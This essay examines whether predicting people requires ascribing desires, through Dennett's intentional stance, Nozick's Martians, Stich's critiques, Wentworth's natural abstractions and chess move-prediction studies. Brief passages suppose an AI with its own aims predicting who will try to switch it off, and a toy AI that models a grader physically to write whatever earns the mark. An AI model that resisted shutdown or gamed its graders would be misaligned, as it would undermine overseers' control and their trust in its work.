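# Does Predicting People Require Attributing Desires to Them?

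## The argument, and the kinds of desire it might require

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting behaviour. Someone who adopts it towards a person, an animal or a machine treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to pursue its desires in light of its beliefs. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the strategy and spent much of his career defending it. He thought that people ordinarily predict one another this way, and that for most purposes they have no practical substitute. His view raises the question of whether any person or system that predicts what people will do has to attribute desires to them, and if so, which ones.

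Dennett introduced the stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess-playing computer as his main example. In *True Believers* (1981), he gave a fuller account of how it works on human beings.

### Three stances

The intentional stance is easiest to understand alongside its two rivals. To predict something from the *physical stance*, one finds out what it is made of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Dennett accepts that the method would in principle work on everything, including people, but a person has far too many parts for anyone to try it.

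Taking the *design stance* toward a thing means ignoring its parts and assuming that it will do what it is designed to do. Almost anybody can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Hearts and kidneys can be treated the same way, since natural selection designed them, in a sense. But this method works only while the clock is in working order, and predicting how the clock will behave when full of liquid helium requires going back to physics.

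The *intentional stance* adds the stronger assumption that the thing is rational. In Dennett's method, we first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

Suppose Marta, a school secretary, hears an announcement at five o'clock that the trains have stopped. She believes it because she heard it, and she knows about the number 38 bus because she has lived in the town for years. She wants to collect her son from his after-school club, which closes at six. Without considering her nervous system, a colleague can predict with some confidence that within ten minutes she will be on the bus or phoning a neighbour, and that she won't be standing on the platform. The recipe doesn't settle whether she will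 take the bus or phone. Dennett doesn't expect such precision. On his account, the stance can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech or a trader's exact purchases, but it does far better with coarser forecasts, such as that the trader will not buy utilities today.

Ascribing a desire in this sense is a step in the predictor's calculation, and it leaves open whether anything in a person's brain or a robot's circuits corresponds to the desire. Stich (2011), in the critical study *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, retells Dennett's example of a robot, Sally, who acts just as a woman, Mary, does but computes her responses by a different method. The desires that predict Mary's actions predict Sally's equally well.

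### Rules for ascribing beliefs and desires

The "ought" in the recipe is not a moral one. It refers to what a well-designed creature in that position would believe or want.

For beliefs, Dennett's working rule is to credit people with all the truths that their experience has made available and that bear on their interests. Exposure is normally enough, so a man who watched someone load a gun will have trouble persuading anybody that he didn't know it was loaded. The rule is restricted to interests because people pass over most of what they could notice. Dennett doesn't typically learn the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers in a room, though he could easily count. False beliefs need a separate explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. Someone falls for a rumour because he rightly believes that Jones told him, that Jones is clever and that Jones meant no deceit. The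 rule for beliefs therefore already depends on desires, because a predictor has to know what interests Marta before deciding which truths she has picked up.

The predictor starts with a short list of desires that nearly everyone has: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. People normally stop asking "Why do you want that?" when they reach one of these answers. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the person believes to be good for them and the best means to what they already want. Bizarre or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. A longer version, which Stich quotes from another of Dennett's papers, starts with survival and procreation and derives from them desires for food, security, health, sex, wealth, power and influence.

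Inferring beliefs and desires from behavior appears circular. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. Treating it as evidence of that desire requires assuming that he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett avoids this circle by basing the attributions on needs that any evolved creature has. If a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without studying its training, because we can safely assume that mice want to eat and avoid danger. This kind of assumption is presumably less safe the further a desire is from such needs.

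Speech lets a predictor attribute more specific desires. Dennett imagines a customer who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. No one could work out that order from the customer's need for food. Dennett adds that language also makes desires more exact than they were. The customer might have been happy with any cold white wine, but having named one, he now has an interest in getting it. The example does not quite fit the recipe, because a waiter who predicts that this customer will eat an omelette relies on what the man said, and hardly at all on what a rational creature in his position ought to want.

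### The argument in steps

The case for ascribing desires runs roughly like this:

1. Human behaviour has patterns in it, so prediction is possible.
2. Nobody can in practice predict people by tracing their physics or by working through the design of their brains.
3. Evolution has made people roughly rational. They mostly believe what they ought to believe, want what they ought to want, and act accordingly.
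4. So a predictor who works out someone's beliefs and desires, and asks what a rational agent would do with them, will usually be right, and will get there quickly.
5. No other practical method does as well.
6. So anyone who needs to predict people has to ascribe desires to them.

The evidence varies greatly in strength across three claims: that ascribing desires works, that it is the most efficient method, and that no predictor can do without it. It is easy to slide from each claim to the next.

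It is hard to dispute that predicting people by attributing desires to them *works*. Dennett asks what would happen if the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. The event would be unparalleled, yet anyone could predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet and suspend the Secretary, that there would be a news conference, and that journalists would write stories, editorials would comment on the stories, and readers would write letters about the editorials. Dennett relies on examples like this one and gives no measured success rate. Some of his examples also require very little from the predictor. When he offers to bet that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would answer "thirty-five" to seven times five, the only desire that matters is the desire to get the answer right.

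The claim that attributing desires is the *most efficient* way to predict people needs a comparison with other methods. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares it with physics. Anyone who thinks about what a person sees and wants can predict that they will duck when a brick is thrown at them, whereas tracing the light from brick to eyeball and the signals from optic nerve to motor nerve would be hopeless. The example shows that attributing desires is more efficient than physics, but a simple learned rule, that people duck when things fly at their heads, gives the same prediction at least as efficiently without mentioning desires.

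Efficiency also depends on who is calculating. In the same paper Dennett describes two men, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he errs less often but works much harder for each forecast, and both get rich. Which method is better depends on how fast the predictor can calculate and how dangerous the mistakes are. Brown's might suit a computer with a great deal of data.

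Step 6 claims that ascribing desires is *required*, which is stronger than what Dennett says. He writes that the intentional stance is "often" the only practical strategy, and that there may someday be others. He comes closest to the full claim when he says we cannot avoid taking the stance towards ourselves, or towards other people if we want to learn from them what they know. But that second case concerns conversation, and a predictor can watch people without talking to them. The philosopher Robert Nozick had challenged Dennett with imaginary Martians who predict human behaviour from physics alone. Dennett also describes a case in which ordinary people give up the stance. An asylum attendant whose patient obsessively resists suggestion learns the pattern of the patient's responses and uses it to manage him, much as one operates a device.

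A *desire-based predictor* works out what someone wants and forecasts the action that serves it. Its serious competitor is a *black-box predictor*, which learns the link from situation to action with no built-in assumption about desires. In 1971 the nearest thing to one was the behaviourism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to predict bodily responses directly from stimuli. Dennett argued that Skinner's successes were really desire-based predictions. The rat in Skinner's box presses the bar because it wants food and believes the bar will bring it, and the box leaves it almost nothing else to do. If we train a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, and then move the bar an inch further away, a law that connects stimuli to bodily movements implies that the mouse will jab its nose into the air, but it will obviously take a fifth step.

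A behaviourist could answer that people are trained to achieve results, such as pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. Dennett replies that a man with this training should then be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, and nobody expects him to be. These are good objections to crude laws of behaviour, but they are weaker against a black-box predictor trained on examples with bars at many distances. The illusion also shows that the predictor must take account of how things look to the man, which concerns his beliefs more than his desires.

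### From cravings to values

Even if the argument succeeds, it matters what sort of desire the predictor has to ascribe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies a desire with a disposition to act. On this theory, someone who desires a mango is ready to do whatever they believe is likely to get them one. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, or to seeing something as good. The action-based theory suits a predictor best, since anyone who knows that a person has such a desire knows roughly what that person will do given the chance. But the theory covers both cravings and life ambitions, so it needs finer distinctions.

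Marta's desires differ in how long they last. At the bus stop she smells the chip shop and wants chips. This is a *momentary want*, a desire that holds now but may soon pass. She also wants her son to do well at school, and she wants this even while she is asleep or filling in attendance forms. This is a *standing desire*, one that lasts across situations even when she isn't thinking of it. Philosophers contrast standing desires with "occurrent" ones, which are active at the moment. This contrast differs slightly from the one between lasting and momentary desires, because a standing desire becomes occurrent whenever it influences what she thinks or does.

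Her desires also differ in whether they serve another desire. She wants the Saturday overtime because it will pay for a school trip, which makes it an *instrumental desire*, a desire for something because it leads to something else she wants. Her desire for her back to stop hurting is a *basic desire*, a desire for something for its own sake. Either kind can be momentary, as with her wish that the bus would hurry up, which is instrumental, and the craving for chips, which is basic.

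She reaches for her phone at supper and wishes she didn't want to. That wish is a *second-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. She also thinks that being around while her son grows up matters more than money, and she still thinks so after asking herself whether she really believes it. This is a *reflective value*, something a person stands by when considering what to want and how to live.

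Now a private school across the city offers Marta a third more pay for longer hours. Three predictors correctly expect her to turn it down. The first knows her reflective value, the second knows only that she has a standing desire to be home by six, and the third knows nothing about her wants but has a record of her refusing two similar offers. If the school also offers her son a free place and lets him do his homework in her office, her reflective value no longer counts against the job, so the first predictor no longer has a reason to expect a refusal. The other two still expect one.

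Dennett's list covers only basic desires and the means to them. It doesn't include fairness, loyalty or religious faith. His rule about things people believe to be good for them might admit some values, but he calls that rule trivial and doesn't develop it. One of his own examples seems to need more than the list provides. He writes that one can be very confident that a politician will side with the unions against his party. Nobody could predict this from the need for food and comfort. One could predict it from a conviction about working people or from the hope of union votes, but Dennett doesn't specify which the predictor should attribute. The argument could be sound at every step and still leave open which kinds of desire prediction requires us to attribute.

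### Machines that predict people

Writers on AI have applied the intentional stance to machines. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for readers concerned with AI safety, recommends that they ask how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, instead of debating whether it really is one. The question about desires comes up when a machine has to predict people. A machine with its own aims would often need to know which people will cooperate, object or try to switch it off. If predicting people well requires attributing deep desires to them, such a machine would have to learn a good deal about human values just to achieve its aims.

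Learning a value does not require adopting it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) argues that a machine intelligent enough to work out what its makers intended would not be motivated to do it merely because it understood. Humans, for example, have discovered that sex is pleasurable because the pleasure led their ancestors to reproduce, but they feel no obligation to serve the process that made them and have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent. Soares adds that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the data to deduce what they care about, and that the difficulty lies in designing it to use those data in the right way.

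The same gap exists between people. A recruiter who knows exactly what Marta values can write an offer she will accept without coming to value the same things.

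## Martian physicists and a dinner guest: could a predictor do without desires?

The most direct way to refute the claim that predicting people requires attributing desires to them is to describe a predictor that manages without doing so, such as Robert Nozick's Martians. As Dennett reports the objection, the Martians are vastly more intelligent than we are, and people are to them what simple thermostats are to clever engineers. An engineer may say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, but doesn't need to, because the wiring explains everything the device does. The Martians understand us just as thoroughly. They see swarms of subatomic particles where we see brokers and sell orders on Wall Street, and they can calculate days in advance which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average.

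Nozick was objecting to Dennett's definition, which says that to have beliefs and desires just is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. If the Martians don't need the stance, we seem to have desires only relative to observers as limited as ourselves. In most of his replies, Dennett tries to show that our desires are an objective matter. But he immediately accepts that the Martians might use physics to predict the future of the whole human race, and says only that they would miss something.

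No real being could predict people this way. A human body alone has roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and Dennett sets aside quantum randomness for the sake of argument. But the claim that *every* predictor must attribute desires has to cover imaginary predictors too, and Dennett does not defend it against this example.

### Five hundred shares of General Motors

Dennett first considers a stockbroker who decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But he could have dialled with the other hand or worded the order differently, with the same effect on the market. Dennett compares the order to a spark plug. Many different devices would fit the socket and run the engine, and someone who doesn't realise this hasn't understood engines. Similarly, Martians who don't realise that countless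 other movements would have placed the same order have missed a real pattern.

It isn't obvious that the Martians would miss what the different finger movements have in common. A Martian that can calculate what will happen can presumably also calculate what would have happened if the fingers had moved differently. With enough of these calculations, it could sort all possible movements into those that lead to the sale and those that don't. It would lack only a short description of the first group. Our phrase for it, "ordering 500 shares", describes an action, and a clerk can process the order without knowing why anyone wants the shares.

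Dennett next brings in desires. He writes that at some points in social life, what people do depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and not on the countless other ways they are alike or different. Ten brokers may differ in age, accent and brain wiring, but all ten will buy if they want the shares and think the price is fair. Someone who knows this can predict what an eleventh broker will do without a new calculation.

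### Mrs. Gardner's phone call

Dennett then imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch as the telephone rings in Mrs. Gardner's kitchen. They hear her greet someone she calls "dear", who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a paper bag containing a bottle of alcoholic fluid.

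The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after working through an enormous number of physical interactions. For example, it has to work out that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid colliding with another vehicle. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, which can't see how he knew that the human who got out of the car at the wine shop would get back in.

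The Earthling knew because he assumed that the caller wanted to get home, wanted the dinner to go well and was willing to do as Mrs. Gardner asked. These are modest desires. The wish for a bottle of wine is a means to an end and won't outlast the evening, and the Earthling doesn't need to know which desires the caller would endorse on reflection. His forecast is also less reliable than the Martian's. If a nail in the road is going to burst a tyre, the Martian has already taken it into account, while the Earthling's prediction will be wrong.

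Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. The Martian is betting against the Earthling, so it already treats him as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. It is then hard to see how the Martian could overlook desires in other humans. Dennett fixes this by having the Earthling learn the Martian language and pass himself off as a Martian.

A member of the audience in Oxford pointed out another gap in the argument. The Martian could include the Earthling's body in its physical calculations and so foresee his forecast. Dennett concedes this in a footnote. He says the Earthling's forecast would appear word by word, as on a Ouija board, as the Martian wrote down its results. But he says the Martian would still be baffled that a piece of mechanism so cut off from the events on the road had produced a true sentence about them.

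The Martian's bafflement might not last, because it can trace every step by which information reached the Earthling. The brain state that would send the caller to the wine shop also shaped what he said on the telephone, and Mrs. Gardner's answers carried some of that information to the Earthling's ears. Critics have also pointed out that a rock could baffle the Martian just as much. Suppose the Earthling looks at a hillside, sees nothing for a rolling rock to catch on, and predicts that the rock will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian that can only compute the exact path from the exact shapes of rock and slope would find this equally miraculous, though nobody attributes desires to the rock. In both cases the Earthling's advantage is that he can tell which details make no difference.

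Dennett's last reply is that the Martians must have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they never apply them to us, because beings that observe, theorise, predict and communicate must view themselves as having beliefs and desires. He adds that he can't see why we would call a being intelligent if it did none of these things. His argument seems right for beings like the Martians. But having a concept is different from needing it for a particular calculation. A computer weather model forecasts storms without any view of itself, and a predictor of people could in principle work the same way.

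### When is a pattern real?

Dennett's claim that the Martians would miss an objective pattern needs a test for when a pattern is objective. Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, he took one from information theory. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the *bit map*, which lists every detail one by one, even if nobody has found that description.

His examples are frames of 900 black and white dots. A simple program prints alternating black and white blocks, like a bar code, and then flips some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the program has flipped one dot in a hundred, sending "bar code, except for these dots" takes far fewer. There are about nine exceptions, and ten bits are enough to specify any position in the frame, so listing the exceptions takes about 90 bits. If the program has flipped each dot with a probability of one half,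 nothing is left of the bar code and no saving can be expected. Between these two cases, the pattern is a matter of degree. The website Geometry Matters reproduces a test by Tyler Millhouse in which six increasingly noisy checkerboard images of 65 kilobytes each compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

The same calculation works for the phone call, using invented numbers. Suppose someone logs the car's position once a minute for an hour, in a town with 1,024 stretches of street. Naming a stretch takes 10 bits, so the full log takes 600. Now suppose the reader knows that the driver wants to go from the office to the wine shop and then home, and that he takes the quickest route. Naming the three places takes 30 bits. Each time the car departs from the expected course, because of a red light or a detour, the log must give the minute (6 bits) and the place (10 bits), and the reader can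 then apply the rule again from there. With ten departures, the whole description takes 30 + 10 × 16 = 190 bits. It remains shorter than the full log for up to 35 departures. By Dennett's test the pattern is real, whether or not any Martian notices it.

This sum leaves out the background knowledge that the reader needs about drivers, shops and dinners. That is a lot of information to predict one journey, but little per journey when it is used for every journey in town. Martínez, working in the tradition that Dennett started, derives a criterion for real patterns from *conditional Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when certain other data are already available. Given what the Earthling already knows, Mrs. Gardner's few sentences are enough to predict most of what will happen in the next hour, but they add nothing to what the Martian can predict,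 because the laws of physics and the present state of every particle already imply where the car will go.

Dennett's test also compares a description only with the bit map, not with other short descriptions. Someone who knew only that this car goes from the office to the wine shop to the house every Friday would save just as many bits on a Friday, without mentioning what the driver wants. So the test can show that talk of desires captures something real, but not that a predictor has to use it. Researchers have tried to measure, using merging cars, whether assuming desires saves more data than the alternatives.

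### Stich's lemonade stand

Dennett has in mind the pattern of rational agents' behaviour, and Stich doubts that people fit it. Dennett's predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and then revises downward. Stich describes buying lemonade from a neighbourhood boy who gives him two cents too little in change. His first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he is cheating or believes a quarter is worth 23 cents. A perfectly rational agent makes no mistakes in arithmetic, so a predictor who keeps assuming perfect rationality could not expect this one.

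Desires cause similar trouble. Stich's Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will mean a week of painful hives, but he buys the bar at the checkout anyway. Brown dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in Nevada looking for a spider to add to his collection. The spider is worth nothing, and he doesn't think it is pretty. It would be odd to say that Brown *ought* to want the spider, but the easiest way to predict his holiday is to know that he wants it.

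Dennett appeals to natural selection to justify expecting rationality, and Stich objects to this too. Selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive, and these can be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids all similar food will hold many false beliefs about food, but may live longer as a result.

In the replies Stich quotes, Dennett grants that people don't work "like mad Leibnizians", deducing what the neighbours will do from pure concepts. In his view, they learn from experience the mistakes others tend to make, and add this to a framework that still rests on what a rational agent would do. A chess player, for example, may say that an opponent will forget about the knight once the queen moves. Dennett regards such forecasts as loose generalisations, and thinks that anyone who gave them rigorous support would turn them into predictions from the design or physical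 stance. He also resists writing a permitted level of error into the theory of belief, which would be like adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves per game.

Stich seems to have the better account of how people predict one another. On his view, we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, so we measure people against ourselves rather than against an ideal. This would explain why familiar mistakes are easy to describe in terms of belief and desire, while very strange ones are hard. It would also put the Martians at a disadvantage if they tried the intentional stance. They couldn't ask themselves what they would do as a small boy with a handful of coins, and would have to learn about human errors by observation, as a black-box predictor does.

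None of this helps Nozick, though. Stich removes the "ought" from Dennett's recipe but keeps the desires. Brown's spider example makes desires more important, because it can't be derived from any list of basic human needs.

The dispute also concerns what a successful prediction proves. Dennett admits that we would be shaken to discover that some "people" were organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich replies that on Dennett's theory this shouldn't matter, because the puppets would still be just as predictable from the intentional stance. If Stich is right, we can predict behavior successfully by attributing a desire even when we would deny that anyone has it.

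### Human values inside a simulation

Work on AI has made the Martian's position practically relevant, because people want to know what a machine learns about human values when it learns to predict humans. John Wentworth researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he imagines a model that simulates every molecule of some human beings, and asks whether the model "knows" their values.

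In one sense, a complete simulation does contain people's values, because whatever makes people value things is there in their molecules. Wentworth extends this to any model with enough general predictive power, whatever its form. Such a model has to predict people as part of the world, so it will have human values embedded in it. But nothing in the simulation labels those values, so predictive power alone isn't enough to make them a goal for an AI. Someone would also have to find them, which Wentworth considers the hard part.

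By this standard, Nozick's Martians also have our desires embedded in their calculations, yet they never use a desire to make a forecast. Wentworth's own comparison with trees shows how weak "embedded" is. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains everything about its trees without having any item that stands for a tree. Dennett's recipe requires much more, because the predictor has to work out a desire and reason from it. The embedding argument could therefore be sound even if nobody has to attribute desires. It also applies only to models that predict the world in general. A program that forecasts which bus Marta the school secretary will catch needn't contain anything about what she would give up for her son.

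Wentworth expects realistic systems to be different, because they won't have the computing power to simulate molecules. Researchers had found that neural networks often represent a tree simply, such as by the activity of a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it and drops the rest. The exact positions of the molecules in a trunk make no difference to someone across the valley, because random motion in the air between hides any effect they have. It therefore makes sense for a system that can't track every molecule to use the summary.

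He thought values might be part of the natural summary of a human, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He later said this estimate had concerned the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, and by then he had raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that the values themselves were a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures.

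That distinction matters for prediction. Two people can share the idea of liberty and disagree about how much safety to give up for it. Likewise, a system may have learned that Marta cares about money and about evenings at home. To predict whether she will accept longer hours for a third more pay, it also needs information about how she weighs the two, or about how she has answered such offers before.

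### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

The idea behind Nozick's Martian came up again in 2024, this time about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth tried to trace his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to a single source. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects natural abstraction and expects powerful AI to think in concepts alien to ours. This puzzled one reader, who thought that a system that talks with people and reasons about them must surely understand their concepts.

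Wentworth replied with a toy model, an AI that represents the whole world directly as quantum fields. The AI simulates people at the quantum level, but none of its reasoning uses human concepts. Anyone giving it an instruction in its own terms would have to specify the instruction field by field.

The reader suggested that such an AI would switch to human concepts when it needed them, just as a physicist ignores relativity when answering a school mechanics question. Wentworth asked why it would need to, since it could simulate what would follow from each sound its loudspeaker might make and then make the sound with the best result. In an exam, it could predict the grader's behavior by treating the grader as a physical object, and write whatever would earn the mark. He added that he was playing devil's advocate and that he expected something closer to what the reader had described.

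The reader then asked why the concepts mattered if the AI did just as well without them. Wentworth answered that "as well" means as judged by the AI's own understanding of its goal. If told to improve a company in a way its owners would accept, the AI might have a very different idea of what counts as the company or as acceptance. Another participant added that such an AI could reliably predict whether a person in the room would approve, but its notion of approval might become wrong once there was no person to predict. A third thought training would help, because an AI that has to predict the next word of a philosopher's book must get good at working out the philosopher's words from the fields.

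The toy model adds little to Nozick on the question of prediction. The model forecasts people perfectly without attributing a desire to anyone. It must express its forecasts in terms its users understand, such as whether the grader will give the mark. But those terms describe actions and words, and Nozick's Martians already made that kind of prediction when they predicted the ink marks on the tape.

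The best case for attributing desires in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* came from a commenter who considered how much computation prediction takes. The commenter argued that people resemble goal-seeking agents closely enough that treating them as such is an efficient shortcut, so an efficient predictor would probably represent their values fairly explicitly. With less confidence, the commenter thought it would also represent how those values would develop as people reflected on them, much as someone watching a young cousin grow up can guess what the cousin will come to care about.

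Another participant objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. The commenter replied that a good predictor would track both, because people use their stated values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do.

In his own comment, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI had something like our concept of an electron, but he expected much larger differences for concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up. He gave "easy to understand" as an example and counted human values among such concepts. Wentworth replied about a year and a half later, around the end of 2025, that "easy *for a human* to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, though he wasn't confident. Such a mind would still use the concept very differently from how we do. If Wentworth is right, the differences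 Yudkowsky expects wouldn't keep an AI from representing what people want.

In reply, one commenter proposed that human concepts come with a certain amount of error, and that a system aiming for much less error would have to use different ones. If so, the concept of desire would suit moderately accurate predictors, but more accurate ones might not use it.

Evidence from inside real networks didn't settle the matter in 2024. One reader noted that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had extracted many recognisable concepts from their language models, but he found this unsurprising in systems trained on human writing. The first author on OpenAI's paper about extracting such concepts from GPT-4 replied that many people overrate how well humans can explain them. Another reply called the evidence weak in either direction. Even 16 million extracted features preserved only the level of performance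 the model would have reached with about a tenth of its training computation. Wentworth's research plan for the following year, *The Plan − 2025 Update*, still treated natural abstraction as the bottleneck for most approaches to alignment.

### Predictors that can't afford the physics

Nozick's objection defeats the claim that *every* predictor must attribute desires, and Dennett barely defends it. A weaker claim, about predictors with limited data and computation, is more plausible. Such a predictor can't track every particle, so it needs a way to ignore most of what happens inside people while keeping what affects their actions. Desires are a good candidate, because one desire can predict behaviour across many situations that look nothing alike. If the wine shop is closed, the Earthling expects the caller to try another one, which a predictor couldn't infer from the rule about what the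 car does on Fridays.

Lack of data and lack of computation play different roles in this argument. Suppose a Martian has unlimited computing power but knows only what Mrs. Gardner said and a great deal about how human bodies are built. It could take every arrangement of particles compatible with the call, weight each by its likelihood, run the physics forward and count how many of the resulting futures have a bottle of wine in the drive. It could make a sensible forecast this way without considering what the caller wants. So a lack of data alone doesn't force a predictor to use desires, although it makes a good assumption about them more valuable. A lack of computation does rule out this method, and every predictor that anyone has built or met has vastly less computation than it requires.

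Even for those predictors, the stories of the Martians and Mrs. Gardner establish less than Dennett's argument needs. Like the thrown brick example, both compare attributing desires only with using physics. Neither includes a system that had learned from a million similar phone calls what usually arrives in the drive afterwards.

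## A chess opponent: how far one assumed desire predicts

Chess provides a comparison that is missing from the example of Mrs. Gardner's phone call. Some chess programs choose moves purely to win, and others have learned from millions of games which moves people play. Researchers have run both kinds on the same positions and counted how often each chose the move the person made.

By 1971, the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict their moves from the program. Dennett wrote that an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the machine to play it. The method also works on people. Dennett later observed that a typical position allows very many legal moves, but only "perhaps half a dozen" have anything in their favor. Sometimes only one does, and it is usually the least bad way out of trouble. So a predictor who assumes that the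 opponent wants to win and plays sensibly can rule out most moves, even if they can't identify the right one.

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so a random guess at the opponent's next move is right about 3% of the time. If the opponent always plays one of six sensible moves, a random guess among those six is right about 17% of the time. A predictor that can rank the six should do better.

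### Perfect rationality as a forecast

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, searches for the move that leads to the best position if both sides then play as well as possible. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) uses it as a benchmark for human decisions. Using its choice to predict a person's move means assuming that the person wants to win and never makes a mistake.

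It also means assuming that the person expects a perfect opponent, which Dennett's recipe does not require. When Dennett predicts a computer's move, he considers whether the computer has information about his failings, such as his inability to see four moves ahead. A player who knows an opponent has this weakness may set a trap that Stockfish would reject as unsound.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well chess engines predict human moves, using games from Lichess, a free website for live chess. Players' ratings rise with wins and fall with losses. The average is 1525, and about a tenth of players are above 2000. The researchers made nine test sets, one for each 100-point band from the 1100s to the 1900s, each with 10,000 games between players in the same band. They dropped the first five moves on each side, which many players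 know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions in each test set. A program scored a match if its one predicted move was the move the person had played.

Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, matched 46% at most. So by assuming only that a player wants to win and is superb at chess, we can predict their exact move at least ten times as often as by chance.

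Prediction depends on skill as well as desire. Every version of Leela aims to win, but a version from early in its training, when it still played very badly, never matched more than 26.3% of moves. Dennett anticipated this problem, noting that he might fail to predict a computer's move simply because he was worse than the computer at finding the best one.

### Weaker engines and human mistakes

Dennett's predictor starts from perfect rationality and revises downward. In chess, the obvious way to do this is to make the engine look fewer moves ahead, as chess websites do to give beginners an opponent they can beat. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried Stockfish at 15 search depths. If weak players were weak only because they looked fewer moves ahead, the shallow versions should have predicted their moves best.

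The strongest versions of Stockfish were the best predictors at almost every level of skill, and every version matched strong players more often than weak ones. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with search depth. At their best, the versions with depths of 1, 5 and 15 matched 39.1%, 35.4% and 41.1% of moves. Stockfish therefore predicts a fairly weak player best when it runs at full strength, although it then plays far better than that player.

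This is probably because people and shallow engines make different mistakes. A beginner may work out a long exchange correctly on one side of the board and overlook a bishop on the other. An engine with a depth limit checks the whole board but misses whatever lies beyond that limit. Dennett can accept this, since his predictor may learn particular errors from experience, but much of the predicting then depends on knowing those errors.

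McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia with the same kind of neural network as Leela, but trained it to predict a human's next move. They made nine versions, one for each rating band, and trained each on 12 million human games, whereas Stockfish needs no record of how people play. Maia is a black-box predictor in this report's terms, because nothing in its design assumes that players want to win. It does learn to estimate who will win, but it doesn't directly use that estimate to predict the move.

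Maia's best result was 52.9%. Each version did best on players at or slightly above the level it had learned from. Even the worst pairing, the version for players rated in the 1900s predicting players rated in the 1100s, reached 46%, equal to the best result of any engine.

Maia predicts a player's move without looking ahead. When the researchers added a small search of ten continuations, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search is essential to Leela's strength because it shifts the choice towards moves that turn out well. It presumably made Maia less accurate because people with a few minutes for a whole game often play a move that looks natural without checking where it leads.

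### Maia-3 and the return of search

In May 2026 Maia-3 set a record for predicting human chess moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves, while the previous best program, Allie, matched 55.9%.

These figures come from a different test than the 2020 one. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) assembled it for *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, which introduced Allie. It has 884,049 positions, all from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, and it covers a wider range of ratings. Maia-3's score should therefore be compared with the original Maia's 51.6% on the same positions. The table also includes Maia-2, which replaced the nine networks with one, and GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI did not design for chess.

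| Program | Looks ahead? | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |

Search had reduced Maia's accuracy, but it raised Allie's very slightly. Zhang and colleagues had Allie predict how long a person would think about each position, and let it search more when the predicted time was longer.

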